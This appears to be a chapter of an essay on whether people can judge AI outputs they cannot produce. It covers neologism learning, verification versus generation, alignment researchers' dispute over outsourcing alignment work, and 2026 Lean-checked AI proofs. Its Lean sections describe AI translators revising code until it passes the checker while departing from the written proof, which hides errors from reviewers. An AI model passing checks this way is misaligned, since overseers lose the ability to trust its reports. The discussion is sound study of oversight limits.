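The grandmasters learned without words, but people deal with language models mainly through words. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people and models divide the world differently, even when they seem to share a term. Their example is a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI researchers found in 2017, a single number inside a network that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Because of the name, it is easy to assume that the neuron matches the human idea of sentiment. With a new word, people would be more likely to remember that the two probably differ in ways not yet discovered.

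Hewitt and colleagues concede that existing words may be enough to describe any new idea at sufficient length, but they think such descriptions would be too cumbersome to use. People who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would find it hard to talk about houseboats or courthouses. This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but new words don't expand the range of concepts people can understand. People who can follow a long description in ordinary language already have the concepts they need, and when no description works, a label will not supply the missing understanding. Hewitt and colleagues agree that people can refer to a concept without understanding it.

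A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. Their method adds a new word to the model's vocabulary and uses it in requests such as "Give me a ___ answer". For each request, they supply one answer that fits the intended concept and one that does not. Training adjusts only the new word's embedding to make the fitting answer more likely. The rest of the model stays frozen, so it behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

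In one test, researchers asked Google's small model Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the right number within ten tries 69 percent of the time. Gemma mostly guessed 5 or 7, and had about a 20 percent chance of success even after 100 tries. When the request included a new word trained to mean "diverse", its guesses became much more varied.

That test gave the model a human concept. To capture one of the model's own concepts, they had Gemma score its own answers and trained a word on the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average. When they asked for "extremely not" good answers, the average was 3.2, and the example they gave was a refusal to provide a tiramisu recipe. A person could learn from this that Gemma rates refusals poorly.

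Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method more thoroughly in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They trained new words for seven simple concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers. On average, a new word moved the model 92 percent of the way from its usual behaviour to that of the training examples, though the word for long answers moved it only 36 percent of the way.

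They then asked the model what the new words meant. To check its explanations, they replaced the new word in a request with each explanation and measured whether the behaviour stayed the same. Detailed descriptions, which a stronger model compiled from the answers to twelve questions, scored 83 percent on average. The first one-word synonym the model offered scored only 25 percent.

Some synonyms worked on models but would mean little to a person. Hewitt and colleagues call these "machine-only synonyms". For example, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word trained to produce one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to four.

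So an explanation can pass this test without helping a human reader. The description for wrong answers told the model to reply with random words or characters and to make spelling mistakes. It scored 127 percent, meaning it produced more wrongness than the training examples did. But someone who relied on it would expect gibberish and be poorly prepared for a fluent answer containing a false claim.

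The most machine-like concept in these tests was "likely", meaning that Gemini's network gave an answer a higher probability than a reference answer. People have no intuition for this property, though a computer can measure it. Requests that used a new word for it succeeded 67 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for requests that gave five examples instead. For short answers, a concept people already have, examples succeeded 92 percent of the time and the new word 74 percent. A new word can therefore let people ask for something they could not recognise themselves, as long as they have a tool that detects it.

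None of these experiments tested whether a person had learned a concept. The researchers could check the model's explanations because they had chosen the training examples and knew what each word should mean. They could not check explanations this way for a concept that a model had formed by itself and that nobody yet understood.

A person who fully understood Gemma's concept of a "good" answer would know only how Gemma rates answers, and those ratings could be wrong. Grandmasters have reason to adopt AlphaZero's concept of a good move because AlphaZero wins. No comparable record exists for most essays or policy advice, so a person who judged them by a model's standards might learn to approve of the model's mistakes.

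## Whether judging an answer is easier than producing it

A person can see that AlphaZero has won a chess game without being able to play as well as it does. If most tasks were like this, premise 3 (that people can judge only what they can understand or check) would be a mild limit, because people could supervise systems far more capable than themselves. How severe the limit is therefore depends on how often checking a solution someone else supplies (verification) is easier than producing one (generation). Computer science has a precise version of this question, which is still open.

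### A puzzle that is hard to solve and quick to check

A host is deciding which of five people to invite. The guest list has to meet at least one of the three conditions in each rule.

1. Ana comes, or Ben comes, or Cleo stays away.
2. Ana stays away, or Dev comes, or Eve comes.
3. Ben stays away, or Cleo comes, or Dev stays away.
4. Ben stays away, or Cleo stays away, or Eve comes.

Suppose someone proposes inviting Ben, Cleo and Eve. Rule 1 holds because Ben comes, rule 2 because Ana stays away, rule 3 because Cleo comes, and rule 4 because Eve comes. Finding a list is also easy here, since there are only 32 to try. With 100 people and 400 rules, a check still needs at most 1,200 look-ups, but there are 2^100 possible lists, or about 10^30. A computer that tried a billion lists per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

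Computer scientists call this kind of puzzle 3-SAT. Good programs rule out many lists at once and often solve very large puzzles quickly, but nobody has found a method that is fast on every puzzle or proved that none exists. "Fast" here means polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the puzzle's size n, such as n² or n³.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. In 3-SAT, the question is whether any guest list meets all the rules, and a list that does is the evidence. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. A polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would give one for every other problem in NP.

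Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, use Sudoku to illustrate P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. They report that the question was still open on 28 November 2026 and that most computer scientists believe the answer is no. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, write that for many problems generating a solution is "provably harder" than checking one. That claim is too strong for 3-SAT, because such a proof would settle P versus NP.

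Even a proof that P and NP differ would have little bearing on premise 3. By definition, NP contains only problems whose solutions are quick to check. The proof would show that some of these problems are hard to solve, but not whether tasks like writing safe software or good economic policy also have solutions that are quick to check.

### OpenAI's claim about the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A related question is how slow the solving has to be. For a puzzle with n people, trying every list takes about 2^n steps. Williams, in *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, lists a method from 1997 that takes about 2^(2n/3), and others have since lowered the exponent further. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that there is a limit to how far it can be lowered. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that, for some positive number δ, no method solves every 3-SAT puzzle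 in 2^(δn) steps. In *Exact Complexity and Satisfiability* (2013), they explain that they call it a hypothesis and not a conjecture because they are agnostic about whether it is true.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, the model found a method that counts the solutions in subexponential time, so 2^(δn) eventually exceeds its running time for any δ > 0. OpenAI says the model found the proof on 16 October and the company checked it the next day in Lean, a language in which a small program can verify every step. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* adds that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, but one that still refutes ETH. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna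 inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic announced that its own model had reached an almost identical proof, also on 16 October.

Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams are organising an independent review, and they have asked people not to treat their involvement as certification. On 7 November, *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) described the result as unconfirmed. Two weeks later, Siggy (2026), a blogger with a doctorate in physics who is not one of the reviewers, was already outlining the argument for general readers in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*. The Lean check and the second proof make a serious mistake less likely, but the review is still needed because specialists have to confirm that the formal statement means what the companies say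 it means.

If the proof holds, it refutes ETH but leaves P versus NP open. ETH implies that P and NP differ, because if 3-SAT has no subexponential method, it has no polynomial one either. But P and NP could differ even if ETH is false. The table shows the gap between polynomial and exponential time. Its middle row is an invented example, not the running time of OpenAI's method.

| Running time | Steps for 100 people | Steps for 10,000 people |
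|---|---|---|
| Polynomial: n³ | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Subexponential: 2^√n | about 1,000 | about 10^30 |
| Exponential: 2^n | about 10^30 | about 10^3,010 |

The new methods also seem to have no practical use. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's version beats trying every list only when a puzzle has more than 10^10,000 variables (people, in the example). That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is roughly 10^80.

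Faster solving would change little for a judge, since a guest list takes the same time to check however quickly a machine found it. But the episode is a reason not to treat the difficulty of solving as an established fact. Anthropic estimated, according to GeekWeek, that more than 800 published papers had assumed ETH.

### Where checking is the harder job

Suppose the host claims that no guest list meets all the rules. A single list that meets them would refute the claim, but it's less clear what would prove it. Sometimes a short argument is enough, as when eight of the rules are about the same three people and together exclude every combination of those three. Nobody knows whether such claims always have a short proof, and most researchers expect that they don't.

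A single test can show that a program has a flaw, but showing that it has none is harder, because successful tests cover only the inputs tried. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests per second would need 585 years to try them all. A formal proof can sometimes cover every input at once, if someone has correctly stated what the program should do.

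Claims that a plan is the best one have the same problem. If the host proposes a list of 60 guests, anyone can count the names and check that the list follows the rules. To show that 60 is the maximum, the host must also show that no list of 61 works, which is again a claim that something is absent. Often a good plan is enough, but a judge who checks only that a plan works will not notice if a much better one was available.

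When effects appear years later, checking them may be simple but comes too late. Anyone can look up whether a pension reform left retired people better off after 30 years, but a developer who wants to train a system on that result can't wait that long. The judge has to use a proxy available now, such as a forecast.

In some cases, checking an answer is clearly harder than producing it. A short program takes minutes to write, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Science faces a milder form of this problem. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that the effort of writing a plausible paper used to filter out careless work. AI has made plausible papers easy to produce, but a reviewer still has to trace each claim back through the evidence, methods and unstated assumptions,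 and every other reader who wants to verify the paper has to repeat that work.

### Many right answers

Judging is difficult in a different way when a question has many right answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes judging as deciding whether a response belongs to the set of correct answers. A judge can compare the response with a single correct answer, but nobody can list the full set when it includes every paraphrase of every acceptable answer.

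Judges often make checking easier by using a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues asked DeepSeek v3 whether another model's answers to hard mathematics questions were correct. Its agreement with the true verdicts was 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When it also had the correct answer to compare with, its agreement rose to 0.98. So at least some checking is easy because somebody has already solved the problem, which won't be true of problems that only the AI system can solve.

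A reference answer can also make the job harder. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a task that asks for any network containing a loop. Looking for a loop is simple, whereas deciding whether two large networks are the same apart from their labels can be difficult. (They call this second problem NP-hard, but no proof of that is known.)

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared judging one answer with identifying all the acceptable ones. In one test, language models received a list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models either judged the words one at a time or wrote out every word that fitted. Chen and colleagues scored both tasks from 0 to 1, penalising omitted words as well as wrong ones. As the models grew from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, their scores rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing.

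On programming tasks, models that were fairly good at judging individual programs wrote test suites that accepted only 19 to 42 percent of correct programs. The suites enforced requirements that nobody had stated. Using them as a grounded reward would penalise most correct programs.

Review did not reliably fix such mistakes. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in answer sets, models detected wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. The study tested models, but the same reason should apply to people, because a reviewer can see a wrong entry on the page but has to think of a missing one. The difficulty nearly vanished when a short rule defined the whole set, though essays, designs and policies rarely have such a rule. The same models scored about 0.99 when asked to write the double-letter rule as a program.

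### The dispute among alignment researchers

AI alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to do what people intend, disagree about what all this implies for oversight. Jan Leike defended the principle that evaluation is easier than generation in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Shoppers can compare phones they could not build, and reviewers can assess a piece of research in much less time than it took to do. Paul Christiano, the first author of the backflip experiment, similarly wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that checking is much easier than producing in almost every field of research and development. If that is also true of alignment research, AI systems could do the research and people could check it.

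Experiments on factual knowledge give this some support. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce the answer, and when training moved on to other material, they lost the ability to produce the answer before the ability to recognise it. However, after the researchers changed a fact and retrained the models, the models gave only the new answer to an open question but accepted both the new answer and the old one as correct when asked to judge them.

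Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, denies that people can rely on evaluation being easier than generation to oversee AI. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he argues that the effects of a very capable system's outputs depend on a world that people only partly understand, so nobody can tell by inspecting an output whether its consequences will be good. He imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physical laws they don't know. He also doubts that any output is both simple enough for people to check and powerful enough to protect the world from other dangerous AI systems.

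The people in Yudkowsky's example could, however, build the machine and feel the cold air. That works if the trial is harmless and the effect shows quickly, but he is concerned with plans that meet neither condition, where a failed trial could kill everyone and leave nobody to learn from it.

Christiano replies that he expects developers to train early systems on smaller tasks with quicker feedback, and then to combine those abilities in large projects alongside people. He thinks these systems probably won't work by producing one enormous plan. The disagreement is partly about what kind of work the systems will do. Many small contributions, each with its own test, would be much easier to supervise than a single plan that people have to accept or reject as a whole, unless the danger lies in how the contributions fit together.

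In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2023) objects that people who could not do a piece of intellectual work themselves usually fail when they try to buy it. His uncle, who runs a septic business, hired someone to write a simple app for keeping track of customers, and the result was a mess. A commenter pointed out that people can notice an app is slow and full of bugs without knowing how to code. Wentworth agreed, and said that his uncle had noticed. But his uncle could not tell competent developers from incompetent ones, so noticing the bugs did not get him a better app.

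Wentworth also gives the example of a portable air conditioner with a single hose, which blows hot air out of the window and so draws warm outside air into the rest of the house. Buyers feel the cold air in front of the machine and give it good reviews. Christiano questioned how much cooling is lost this way and thought the buyers less mistaken than Wentworth did. Even so, the buyers were checking the part of the result they could feel.

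Jonathan Paulson objected that Wentworth's argument would also count against ordinary delegation. Most office work is delegated, he said, and Tim Cook could not have designed the iPhone himself. Wentworth answered that outsourcing usually succeeds because the buyer could have done each piece of the work, the product is standardised, or other experts notice bad work. Patients are easily fooled by placebos, for example, but doctors have some idea of which treatments should work.

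A commenter called DirectedEvolution gave a better answer, arguing that a buyer needs a test of success more than expertise. The Apollo programme was very hard to engineer, but anyone could see the astronauts land on the moon and return, so a president with no knowledge of rockets could have offered a prize for that result. Louis XV could not have bought a smallpox vaccine this way, because eighteenth-century medicine had no standard way to measure whether a treatment worked. Wentworth largely accepted this argument, and both agreed that alignment research has no test of success yet.

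DirectedEvolution then suggested that AI systems might help invent one, with people checking their proposals. Wentworth compared this to a client who knows too little geometry to judge a drawing, and so hires someone to plan how to judge it. She would need to understand some geometry to judge the plan. I think this objection rules out delegating every level of checking at once, but not gradual progress. Wentworth himself expects people to be able to delegate more as they understand more.

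Both sides can be right about difficulty and still disagree about safety, because there is a limit to what a judge can check even if checking is easier than producing. Suppose that checking an answer takes half the skill of producing it, and that a judge has 100 units of skill. The judge can then check answers that took up to 200 units to produce, which is enough for a system with 150 units but not for one with 300. Leike accepted that there is such a limit in his 2023 talk. Easier evaluation delays the oversight gap, and whether it does more depends on how far AI help can raise the limit.

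### Meno's question and Goldman's two experts

The puzzle about buying expertise is very old. In Plato's *Meno*, Meno asks Socrates how he can search for something when he has no idea what it is, and how he would recognize it if he found it.

Socrates answers with a demonstration. He draws a square with sides of two feet and asks an enslaved boy, who has never studied geometry, for a square with twice the area. The boy suggests doubling the sides, then counts and sees that this gives 16 square feet when he needs eight. He tries sides of three feet and gets nine. Socrates then draws the diagonal of the original square, and the boy agrees that a square built on it has the right area.

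Socrates concludes that the boy is recollecting what his soul already knew. A simpler explanation is that the boy could count and knew what the answer had to achieve, even though he did not know the answer itself. The guest puzzle is similar, because the rules define exactly what a good list is. Meno's question is much harder to answer when people also lack a standard for judging answers, as they might when asking an AI system for a just constitution.

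The philosopher Alvin Goldman studied a modern version in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). A novice hears two experts disagree and can't evaluate the question directly. Goldman lists five sources of evidence that the novice might use:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. what people who assess experts think of them, including their credentials
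4. their interests and biases
5. their track records.

A novice listening to two experts argue may not understand their premises, but can notice whether one keeps answering objections while the other ignores them. Goldman calls this indirect justification. This evidence is weak because a fluent speaker can seem to win while being wrong, and chatbots are very fluent.

The number of experts matters only if they judge at least partly independently. Suppose that each expert is right 80 percent of the time, and that the novice at first thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. One endorsement makes the claim 80 percent likely. A second, independent endorsement raises the odds from four to one to 16 to one, or about 94 percent. But if the second expert always repeats the first, the probability stays at 80 percent. Ten copies of one AI system are closer to ten people repeating one expert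 than to ten independent experts, and different systems trained on much the same text may share many errors.

Someone competent has to award credentials, so relying on them moves the problem to another judge. A judge can investigate the interests of a person with a salary or a political party more easily than those of a trained network, although the judge knows that RLHF rewards a system for answers that people approve of.

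Goldman thought that track records could be good evidence. A novice can't follow an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse, but can look at the sky on the predicted day. Enough successes give the novice reason to trust the astronomer on questions that no novice can check. Spectators came to trust AlphaGo in this way. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that people can accept an authority on its record without understanding its reasoning, but only if they can still assess its performance for themselves. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that a very large difference in ability threatens that condition. A good record on eclipses is also little help in judging a system's answers about something unlike eclipses.

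### Weak performers who saw better answers

Goldman's novice at least knows that the experts know more. The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999) that weak performers often don't realise how weak they are, because recognising good work takes the same knowledge as producing it.

In one of their studies, students at Cornell University took a test of English grammar. The lowest-scoring quarter averaged the 10th percentile but guessed that their scores were at about the 61st. Some weeks later, the researchers asked 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter to grade five tests by other students, which ranged from poor to good, and then rate themselves again. The top group raised their estimates, which had been too low. The bottom group did not lower theirs, even after seeing better answers than their own.

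The grades themselves are more relevant to judging AI outputs. Kruger and Dunning measured how closely each person's grades correlated with the true scores, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. The correlation averaged 0.66 in the top group and 0.37 in the bottom group, so the weaker students could tell good work from bad to some extent, but considerably less well than the top group.

Critics have attacked the study's best-known finding, the large overestimates at the bottom. In 2002, Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller argued that most of it could be explained by two simpler effects, that people tend to rate themselves above average and that their guesses are only loosely related to their scores. If everyone guessed the 65th percentile regardless of ability, the bottom quarter, whose true average is 12.5, would overestimate by 52.5 points, and the top quarter, at 87.5, would underestimate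 by 22.5. A graph of these numbers would look much like Kruger and Dunning's, even though weak performers had no special difficulty judging themselves. In 2020, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski tested 929 people with methods meant to avoid this artefact and found little sign of the Dunning-Kruger effect in estimates of intelligence.

This criticism weakens the grading result much less, because that result compares people's marks with other students' scores and doesn't depend on how they rate themselves. But it comes from 36 people and one subject. The finding that people failed to learn from better answers is less secure, because a student who believes that most people do well may not be surprised by a good test. In another of their studies, Kruger and Dunning gave some people a short logic lesson that taught them how to check answers, and the weak performers among them then rated themselves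 more accurately.

Judging grammar is also little easier than producing it, because correcting a sentence takes nearly the same knowledge as writing it correctly. Kruger and Dunning noted that most people do know they can't translate Slovenian proverbs. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, observes that some checks in mathematics are bounded and take little effort, while others take almost as much competence as doing the work. A student who could never have found an integral can confirm it by differentiating, which is a routine procedure. The student has no such routine for checking whether the integral was the right model of the problem. Osano recommends that students delegate to AI only as much as they can independently verify, and for the choice of model, that may be no more than they could have done themselves.

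## AI-written proofs that mathematicians could not follow

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had wanted for decades, but few people could follow the proofs. Mathematicians accepted several of the results anyway because a small computer program had checked every step. Few fields have such a strong way to check work that nobody understands, so mathematics is one of the easier fields in which to judge AI outputs that people cannot follow. Even there, some important questions remained open after the program's check.

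### The Navier-Stokes paper

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down after a finite time, which they call blow-up. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each one. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that blow-up can happen.

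According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), some 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and produced around 130 billion tokens. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need roughly 740 years to read them all. The resulting paper is 166 pages long. At 500 words a page, that is less than a millionth of the output, and the same reader could read it in under six hours.

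Understanding the argument took much longer. Two weeks after the announcement, James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper does not explain which parts are important and which are routine. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University called it terribly written. Buckmaster was not a neutral reader, since he had been working on a rival proof and was in a dispute with OpenAI, but the other two had much the same complaint.

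Few mathematicians thought the result was wrong, however. OpenAI had also published a version of the proof in Lean, and it passed Lean's checks. Gómez-Serrano told NPR that this was the basis for the consensus.

### What Lean checks

A Lean file contains a theorem, the definitions it uses and a proof. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* describes how Lean checks the file in two stages. A large program called the elaborator translates the writer's shortcuts into a very simple language. A much smaller program called the kernel then checks each step against fixed logical rules.

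One example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. The file defines an even number as two times some whole number. The proof starts from a = 2m and b = 2n, substitutes to get a + b = 2m + 2n, and rewrites this as 2(m + n), which is even by definition. The kernel confirms that a rule allows each step. The proof fails if the writer leaves out anything it needs.

The kernel needs only the finished proof, not the 740 years' worth of reading that the agents produced while finding it.

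Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* acknowledges, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to affect them all. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, said in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that people had run the Navier-Stokes code through checkers they built themselves, and that it passed.

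Human referees are often less than fully certain that a proof is correct. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges. According to Xataka, twelve referees spent four years on it and said they were 99 percent sure. Hales then started a project to have a computer check the proof, which took until 2014.

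But suppose the file on even numbers had defined "even" as three times some whole number. The same proof, with 3 in place of 2, would pass, because the sum of two multiples of three is a multiple of three. The kernel would have verified a true theorem about multiples of three instead of even numbers. Someone has to read the definitions and the statement and decide whether they match what people meant.

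On 12 November, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in computer-checked mathematics, published four questions to ask about any proof "verified in Lean":

1. Is the statement the right one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

Software can do nearly all the work of answering the last three. The question about the statement needs people who know the subject.

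Good answers to all four would still not explain the theorem. Knowing that a result is true, knowing that it is the result one asked for, and understanding why it holds are three different things. Mathematicians used to get all three together because they confirmed a theorem by following its proof. In the Navier-Stokes case, Lean verified only that a formal theorem was true, so they needed other ways to check that it was the result they had asked for and to understand why it held.

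### A written proof and a different Lean proof

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean code differs from the argument in the 166 pages, so the code does not confirm that argument.

One difference is in the paper's estimate (8.19), which concerns a function F and a second function whose derivative in a certain direction is F. The estimate uses the size of F's derivatives to limit the size of the second function's derivatives. To limit the first m derivatives, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F, while the corresponding Lean code uses m + 5.

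The code does not establish (8.19) as written, because its estimate needs more information and is therefore weaker. The two estimates differ because their proofs get their limits from different infinite sums. The Lean version of another estimate, (10.19), contains an extra quantity and comes from a substantially different argument.

These differences need not invalidate the theorem. The functions in (8.19) have derivatives of every order, so a fifth extra derivative is always available, and the Lean proof reaches its conclusion with the weaker estimate. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other paper because the Lean code gives no assurance that it is correct, though they do not claim that it is wrong.

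Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the code does solve the Navier-Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Superinteressante mentions a separate debate about whether the result answers the original question.

Bastounis and colleagues used a school-level theorem to show how such a mismatch arises. The theorem states that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². This factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 and the original expression gives 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who knew only that the code had passed Lean's check might conclude that the original argument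 was sound.

An AI system translating a written proof into Lean revises its code until it passes Lean's check. The code passes if it proves the theorem, even if it doesn't follow the written argument. If that argument contains an error, the system can succeed only by proving the theorem another way. So a reader who trusts the written proof because the Lean code passed could learn a false lemma from it.

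Bastounis and colleagues used ChatGPT to help compare the two Navier-Stokes proofs. They told it which estimate worried them, and it pointed out the discrepancy within about three minutes. They still describe checking both versions by hand as delicate and very time-consuming.

### Why faithful translation is hard

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system could translate all of mathematics faithfully. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. This seemingly trivial statement depends on whether such an n exists, because otherwise r has no value.

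The equation x + y = n always has a solution, x = n and y = 0. So no n fits the definition, r is undefined, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate the passage. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A straightforward translation therefore sets n to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts it.

The problem is easy to spot in this equation, but for equations with enough unknowns, no program can always determine whether a suitable n exists. This follows from work on Hilbert's tenth problem, which was to find a general method of telling whether such equations have whole-number solutions. Even a machine that could tell which programs eventually stop could not always determine whether a suitable n exists.

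This rules out a translator that is right about every possible text, a standard that human translators could not meet either. It may still be possible to check any particular translation. Few textbooks contain a definition like this one, so evidence from ordinary mathematics is more relevant to people who want to use these systems.

Some of that evidence is bad. In the spring of 2026, Meta claimed to have translated 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. It reported formalising 56 percent of the target statements in one book, but a Lean user who examined the book could not find a single accurate translation. Other AI systems had done most of the project's checks for faithfulness.

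In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had more success with shorter proofs. Their system splits a written proof into small steps and translates the doubtful ones into Lean. A language model then scores how well each translation preserves the meaning of the step, and the Lean result counts only if the score is high enough. On a set of 350 olympiad problems, the system found the first error in a proof, or correctly reported that there was none, 81 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent when the same language model judged the proofs directly. On 200 university problems, the figures were 84.5 and 75 percent. The system was still wrong on about one in five olympiad proofs and one in six university proofs.

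### 722 papers on 372 problems

Many experts will volunteer to read the formal statement of a single famous theorem, but OpenAI soon produced many more results. On 21 September, OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model behind the Navier-Stokes proof had resolved more than 100 open problems, at a pace that surprised the company's mathematicians. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems.

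*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) described the release four days later. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and claimed full solutions to 63 percent of the 372 and special cases of another 27 percent. About 42 percent came with a complete Lean certificate, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer consider normal for research at this level.

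Even a paper with a certificate needed an expert to read its statement, and the others needed someone to read the whole proof. At one paper a week, a single specialist would need about 14 years to settle the whole release. The papers also depend on one another. One 62-page paper, which claims that no algorithm can tell, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions, relies on two other unconfirmed papers from the same release.

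Others were easier to trust. A 199-page OpenAI paper deals with the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann Hypothesis, proposed in 1859, says that all the zeros of interest have real part 1/2. The paper proves the weaker claim that none has a real part above 7/8. The formal version of this claim takes nine lines and uses a definition that was already in Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library, so Leech and colleagues thought the statement was unlikely to be misleading.

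In November, Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* gave the number of manuscripts as 719. Later that month, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* counted 706 results. Neither article explains how its figure relates to the original 722.

### Yang-Mills and the question people asked

On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang-Mills theory exists. Physicists use this theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions match experiments very closely, but mathematicians wanted a rigorous construction, which is one part of another Millennium problem. The other part, the mass gap, is to show that the theory predicts no massless particles. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* notes that the new proof gives no insight into the mass gap.

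OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who withheld it while they checked it. On 10 November, the committee said it was satisfied that the theory exists. It published about a million lines of Lean code but not the written proof, which it said it did "not claim to fully understand".

Douglas, Gross and colleagues later explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that a computer could determine whether the formal proof was valid, but that it was harder to determine whether it proved the theorem OpenAI had announced. At first, OpenAI's formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructs is Yang-Mills theory. The committee had to devise stronger tests, which the submission passed. On 25 November, after criticism of the secrecy, the committee released all the remaining material it held, marking each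 item as unassessed.

The argument continued after the proof passed those tests. Peter Woit (2026), in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, points out that the official description of the problem excludes "weak existence" unless the solver also proves further properties of the theory. A weak existence proof constructs a sequence of approximations and shows that some of them must approach a limit, but it shows little about that limit. Similarly, an endless list of numbers between 0 and 1 must cluster somewhere, but we can't tell where from that fact alone. Woit says OpenAI proved existence only in this weak sense.

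Woit's posts are polemical, but this objection rests on the text of the problem, which Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten wrote. Jaffe was on the committee that accepted the proof, and Witten called it a "very important milestone". So experts can disagree about whether a theorem is the one they asked for even when nobody disputes that the Lean code is valid, and running the kernel again would not settle the disagreement.

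The written proof also covers two larger theories. According to Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, assessments of that material were still highly incomplete in late November.

### A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with no paper

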